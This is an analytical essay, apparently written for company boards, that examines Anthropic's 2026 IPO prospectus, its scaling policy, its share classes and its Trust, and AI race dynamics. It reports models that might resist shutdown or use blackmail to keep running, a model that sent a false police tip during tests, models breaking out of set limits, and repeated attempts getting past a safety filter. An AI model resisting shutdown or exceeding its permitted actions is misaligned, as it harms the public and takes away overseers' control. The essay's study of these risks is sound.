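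This kind of filter restricts customers less than a ban but is weaker against a patient attacker. If it catches 99% of dangerous requests and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 100 times has about a 63% chance of getting at least one request through. Closing the accounts of people who keep trying would reduce that chance a lot. A director who hears that a filter is 99% effective should ask how it performs against someone who doesn't give up, and how quickly staff notice that person.

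The defenders had the model to themselves for about two months. OpenAI concluded in August that its Astra model might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, roughly four months after Mythos. The companies measure hacking ability differently, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that Anthropic could have given the defenders more time before rivals caught up. Anthropic had a commercial reason not to, because it had confidentially filed on 1 June for an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. Nothing public shows that the filing influenced the launch, but a board should ask whether it did.

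### The Responsible Scaling Policy

In the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels, modeled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. In that version, from September 2023, the company promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind what its models could do. It first applied the third level in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out that the model would help someone with basic training make a biological or similar weapon.

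Under the second version of the policy, from October 2024, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether a model's safeguards were good enough. The board approved changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with power over the board. The directors left decisions about individual models to the two executives, whereas OpenAI's committee can stop an individual release.

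Anthropic's executives seem to have kept Mythos off the market on their own judgement rather than because the company's policy required it. The 2025 text set thresholds for chemical, biological and similar weapons and for automated AI research, but it listed hacking only as something to investigate. The decision is to the executives' credit, but the same discretion would let them release the next model without breaking a rule.

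In February 2026 a third version dropped the promise to pause even if its competitors didn't. It separated what Anthropic would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic now offered a public roadmap of safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models, some of which outsiders would review. According to Time magazine, the company committed to delaying development only if its leaders believed both that Anthropic was ahead in the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, told the magazine that it wouldn't help anyone if Anthropic stopped training models.

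A promise that a company would break under pressure has little value, so there is a case for replacing it with one the company might keep. But under the new condition, if two developers each believe the other is slightly ahead, neither has to slow down. The company also judges its own lead, and a low estimate allows it to continue.

### Benefits and warnings in the prospectus

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must file a prospectus, a document describing its business, finances and risks. Anthropic publicly filed its prospectus on 26 October 2026. According to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, 93 of the document's 335 pages are about risks, compared with 38 of more than 250 in the prospectus of the rocket and AI company SpaceX.

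| Subject | What Anthropic expects to gain | What it warns of |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | Leaps in curing diseases | Criminals could use AI to design biological weapons |
| The economy | Higher productivity in every sector | Disruption greater than that from earlier technologies |
| AI that helps build AI | Faster research, which it says it needs to keep up with rivals | Progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models" |

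Anthropic's most quoted warning is that advanced AI systems could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if developers use too few safeguards, and particularly if people misuse, copy or weaponise the systems or let them act with great independence. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the company also warned that models could "resist shutdown" and resort to blackmail to keep themselves running. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* adds that Anthropic has committed $200 million to studying the economic disruption from AI with governments.

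The warning about testing matters most to a board, because safety frameworks depend on tests. Anthropic said tests might fail because new models could arrive too quickly for staff to examine them properly, or because a model that helps to build the next one could pass on a flaw that would be "difficult to detect or remediate". Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February.

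There is already some evidence that staff can miss what a model does. In October Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal work. In July, one model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune and The Business Times. Anthropic described the overall impact as minimal and cut off live internet access for its internal evaluations.

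The prospectus gives no probability for any of these outcomes and no calculation weighing cured diseases against catastrophe. It presents neither the benefit nor the risk in a form that a reader could use in Charles Jones's model.

### Why risk factors are weak evidence

The "risk factors" section tells investors what could reduce the value of their shares and protects the company against lawsuits from them. Under American law, if a company leaves out an important fact when it first sells shares, investors who lose money can sue the company, its directors and its bankers. They can't sue just because a disclosed risk never happened, so lawyers have much more reason to add risks than to remove them. Jay Ritter, who studies IPOs at the University of Florida, told CBS News that sprawling lists of risks are common.

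Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which reviews these documents, may also ask a company to say more about its risks, as National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* explains. Anthropic's amended filing of 2 November contained new text on AI safety, according to Rijo's (2026) *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. The addition could reflect a question from the SEC, a new event or a change of mind.

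The State of AI, a website, argues that the prospectus is better evidence than anything the company had published before, because Anthropic makes statements in a prospectus under threat of liability, whereas for years it could talk about extinction without penalty and even gain customers by it. Liability does discourage a company from hiding a danger it believes in, so the directors probably regard catastrophe as possible. But liability does little to discourage exaggeration, and it doesn't require the company to rank its risks.

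The blogger thezvi, who read the document closely, accuses Anthropic of the opposite fault. The blogger argues that the company mentioned existential risk only briefly, treated the control of its models mostly as an ordinary engineering problem, and played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety, so as to sound like a normal business. The section's length supports neither view, since much of it covers routine matters such as keeping staff and finding enough computers.

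Many of the warnings also end with harm to the company's business. Anthropic wrote, for example, that losing the ability to evaluate its models could adversely affect its business. That is the right way for a shareholder to measure a lawsuit or a lost customer, but it is useless for measuring human extinction. As thezvi remarks, an investor choosing between Anthropic's shares and its bonds can ignore the possibility that AI kills everyone, because both would then perform identically. A rising share price therefore contains no information about that risk.

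Better evidence would be a record of the largest chance of disaster the directors would accept, a test result that would make them stop, or a profitable release they refused. A prospectus doesn't have to include any of these.

### Harm too large to insure

Anthropic also told investors that any single insurer, and perhaps the whole insurance industry, may lack the money or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident. CBS News notes that insurers have never had to write such policies.

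Insurance works when many separate risks average out. Suppose 10,000 houses each have a one-in-1,000 chance per year of a fire that costs $300,000. The insurer expects about ten fires and $3 million of claims, so it can charge $400 a house, collect $4 million and usually make a profit. Now suppose 10,000 companies run the same AI model, and there is a one-in-1,000 chance per year that a flaw costs all of them $300,000 each on the same day. The average annual loss is still $3 million, but in the bad year $3 billion of claims bankrupts the insurer. The insurer also wouldn't know that the chance was one in 1,000, because it has no past cases to count.

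Anthropic could pay for only a small part of the harm from a catastrophe. At the end of June it held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to thezvi. At $10 million per life, that would compensate for about 13,000 deaths. Its whole market value in early December, about $1.66 trillion, would cover 166,000 deaths, but the shares would lose most of that value after such a disaster. Saeri and colleagues set the threshold for a catastrophe at one million deaths, which is a $10 trillion loss at the same rate, and the victims would bear almost all of it.

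Nuclear power has a similar problem. American law requires operators to buy the private insurance that is available and to pay into a shared fund after a major accident, and it caps their liability. AI developers have no comparable fund. Besides paying claims, an insurer inspects the risk, prices it and may demand changes before covering it. Directors of an uninsurable project don't get that outside review, so they need to find someone else independent who can refuse to approve their precautions.

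### The state of the listing

Despite the warnings, Anthropic (2026) priced 980 million shares at $83 each on 18 November, and trading began on Nasdaq the next day. The offering raised $81.3 billion, more than any previous stock market debut, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*. finanzen.at's *Where Will Anthropic Stock Be in 5 Years?* (2026) reports a total of about $93.5 billion, which is consistent with the banks having used their option to buy 147 million more shares at the same price.

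The shares closed at about $97 on the first day, fell as low as $73.85 within the first seven sessions, and reached a record close of $126 on 4 December. They will join the Nasdaq 100 index on 21 December, according to *Anthropic Aktie auf Rekordhoch* (2026). Funds that track the index will then have to buy them, so people who save through those funds will own part of the company, including people who have never read a prospectus.

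### Who can say no

Those savers will have little influence. Anthropic has five classes of share and is selling only one to the public (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The table is based on Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

| Class | Holder | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and other investors | One per share | Yes |
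| N | Mainly business partners | None, unless the law requires them | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | No |
| F | The seven co-founders, through one share | 50.1% on general matters, including the other directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The Trust is meant to have five trustees who know about AI safety, national security, public policy or social enterprise and have no financial stake in the company. Its chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works in global health. Trustees choose their own successors. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the Trust cannot dismiss the chief executive, but the directors it elects can. The disclosed arrangement also does not give the Trust power to stop a particular release.

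According to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*, each of the seven founders has one vote on how to use the Class F share, so any four can decide. The founders own only about 10% of the company, a stake worth roughly $150 billion at the offer price. They have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. The pledge weakens their personal interest in a higher share price but doesn't remove it, because the remaining 20% would still be worth about $4 billion per founder.

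The Trust and the founders can block each other on some questions. For example, Anthropic could give up its status as a public benefit corporation only if the board proposed it and holders of a majority of the votes approved it. The founders hold that majority by themselves, but the Trust's directors could refuse to propose the change. In a dispute about a dangerous model, the Trust's directors can outvote the other directors, and the founders cannot use their 50.1% of the votes to remove them.

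However, by thezvi's reading, the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. Employees vote through their Class E shares, almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. On that reading, Anthropic's founders and staff can reverse a decision with a vote, whereas OpenAI's employees had to threaten to resign to reverse their board's decision in 2023. Even before the listing, Fortune (2026) had reported on a paper that rated Anthropic's structure above OpenAI's but pointed to a "kill switch" that would let a large enough majority of investors end the arrangement.

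The Trust has also been slow to use its power. Kingston, a business ethics professor, notes that its appointees first became a majority of the board on 14 April 2026, when the Trust chose Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis. Another appointee, Jay Kreps, resigned in May. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), his seat was still empty in early October, leaving Trust appointees with three of the six filled seats and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, with the deciding vote in a tie. The prospectus promises the Trust a majority of the "authorized" seats, so a vacancy can leave its appointees without a majority of the sitting directors.

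At the time of the filing, the members of the board's safety and risk committee were Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Neither is an AI researcher, whereas the chair of OpenAI's committee, Zico Kolter, is a machine-learning professor. thezvi makes a similar complaint about the Trust, that it is a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The stock exchange treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" because of the Trust's power over the board, and exempts it from some rules about independent directors. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on the committee that nominates directors.

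On safety questions, Anthropic's directors must weigh shareholders' interests, which OpenAI's directors must ignore. Anthropic warned investors that its decisions "may conflict with short, medium or long-term financial interests", but the directors' duty to balance interests does not require them to put safety first.

### Whether a careful company has to stay at the frontier

Anthropic justifies building a technology it fears by arguing that others will build it anyway, so the world is safer if a careful company is among the leaders. That argument holds only if rivals are close behind, Anthropic is more careful than they are, its position lets it improve their behaviour, and its presence doesn't speed up the race so much that the gains disappear.

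The events of 2026 support the claim about rivals, since OpenAI had a model with possibly Critical hacking ability within months of Mythos. The claim about care is less certain. Anthropic kept Mythos from the public, but OpenAI also held back a model and paused training twice, and both companies found that their models had broken out of the limits set for them.

AI companies have influenced each other both to adopt safety rules and to weaken them. OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework three months after Anthropic published its scaling policy, and both match safeguards to tested capabilities. But OpenAI can now loosen its rules if a rival releases a dangerous system without safeguards, and Anthropic changed its own partly because competitors were not stopping. When each company's rules depend on what the others do, a company that weakens its rules gives the others an excuse to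 do the same.

The Paypers reports that OpenAI hurried to raise money before Anthropic's listing and cut the prices of its cheaper models. Some of that would have happened without Anthropic, but in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, each additional firm pushes the whole industry to spend more on speed and less on safety.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the answer depends on this last effect. Suppose someone will certainly build a very powerful system, and the chance of catastrophe is 10% if a careless company builds it first and 6% if the careful one does. If the careful company competes and has a one-in-four chance of winning, the risk falls from 10% to 0.75 × 10% + 0.25 × 6%, or 9%. But if its presence shortens everyone's schedule and adds one percentage point to both figures, the risk returns to 10%. Nobody has measured either effect, so a director who accepts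 the argument is guessing that the company's care lowers the risk more than the added haste raises it.

A joint slowdown would avoid the problem, because no company would fall behind by being careful. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei called for one in September and that Sam Altman and Elon Musk echoed him. Amodei had warned that within six to 12 months AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that could take over the entire internet. According to thezvi, Anthropic commits in the prospectus to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, but says the rest of the slowdown has to cover the whole industry.

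That condition makes sense in a prisoner's dilemma, but someone who will slow down only if everyone else does can say so without expecting to be held to it. An agreement would need rules that the companies could check, and those are hard to write. Governments can count chips more easily than they can measure what models can do, but Kaplan wrote on 4 December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in capabilities and that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations. A limit on computing power alone would therefore miss much of the progress. Rivals who agree to hold back products may also break competition law, so a government would probably have to approve the agreement or impose it.

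A company's actions without an agreement are better evidence of its sincerity. MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Jumps 15.9%* reports that Amodei has said Anthropic moved the main training run for its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve safety and security. The delay is a disadvantage in a fast market, though perhaps a smaller one than it seems. Anthropic was so short of computers in the third quarter that it paid extra for them, and postponing the run leaves more of them free for paying customers. The automated MarketBeat alert listed the delay as bad news for the shares, which rose 15.9% that day.

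By signing long contracts, however, the board has made one of its own safety options, a long pause, much more expensive. By the November filing, Anthropic had promised to pay about $895 billion, mostly for computing, which is 11 years of sales at October's annual rate of $81 billion. It has to pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft about $250 billion of that whether or not it uses the capacity. Anthropic can afford a six-week pause, but a two-year pause with flat or falling sales could ruin it.

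### The case against Anthropic, and its reply

David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton business school, told CBS News that Anthropic is asking investors to fund a race towards more independent AI "while acknowledging that capability could outpace safety". This is the main criticism, and it is strongest where the prospectus describes AI that improves AI. Anthropic says that its tests may not keep up with such systems and, as thezvi reads the filing, that it will lose to its rivals without them. The business plan therefore depends on the systems that Anthropic is least sure it can check. An aircraft regulator would not accept a company's need to build a plane as a reason to allow one that might be too complicated to inspect.

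Some employees agree with the critics. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) reports that an Anthropic researcher resigned in September, warning that the leading laboratories were "gambling with our lives", and that a colleague put the chance of human extinction from AI above 10%. These people know the work well, but the 10% is a personal judgement, like the other estimates, with no record of accurate forecasts behind it. The critics also rarely show that the danger would fall if Anthropic withdrew. Its researchers and customers would move to other developers, some of which might take fewer precautions.

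Anthropic replies that this is its purpose. Its founders told prospective shareholders that they had started the company "to help the world realize AI's benefits and avoid its dangers", and they present the share sale as a way to do that by gaining money and a position to influence the industry. But the same reply would justify almost any release, since there will always be a rival to point to, and the people making it own shares worth about $150 billion at the offer price. They could make it easier to test by saying what would prove them wrong, such as how far rivals would have to fall behind, or how badly a safety test would have to go, before Anthropic would stop on its own. Anthropic's 2023 promise contained half of such a rule, which the company removed in February 2026.
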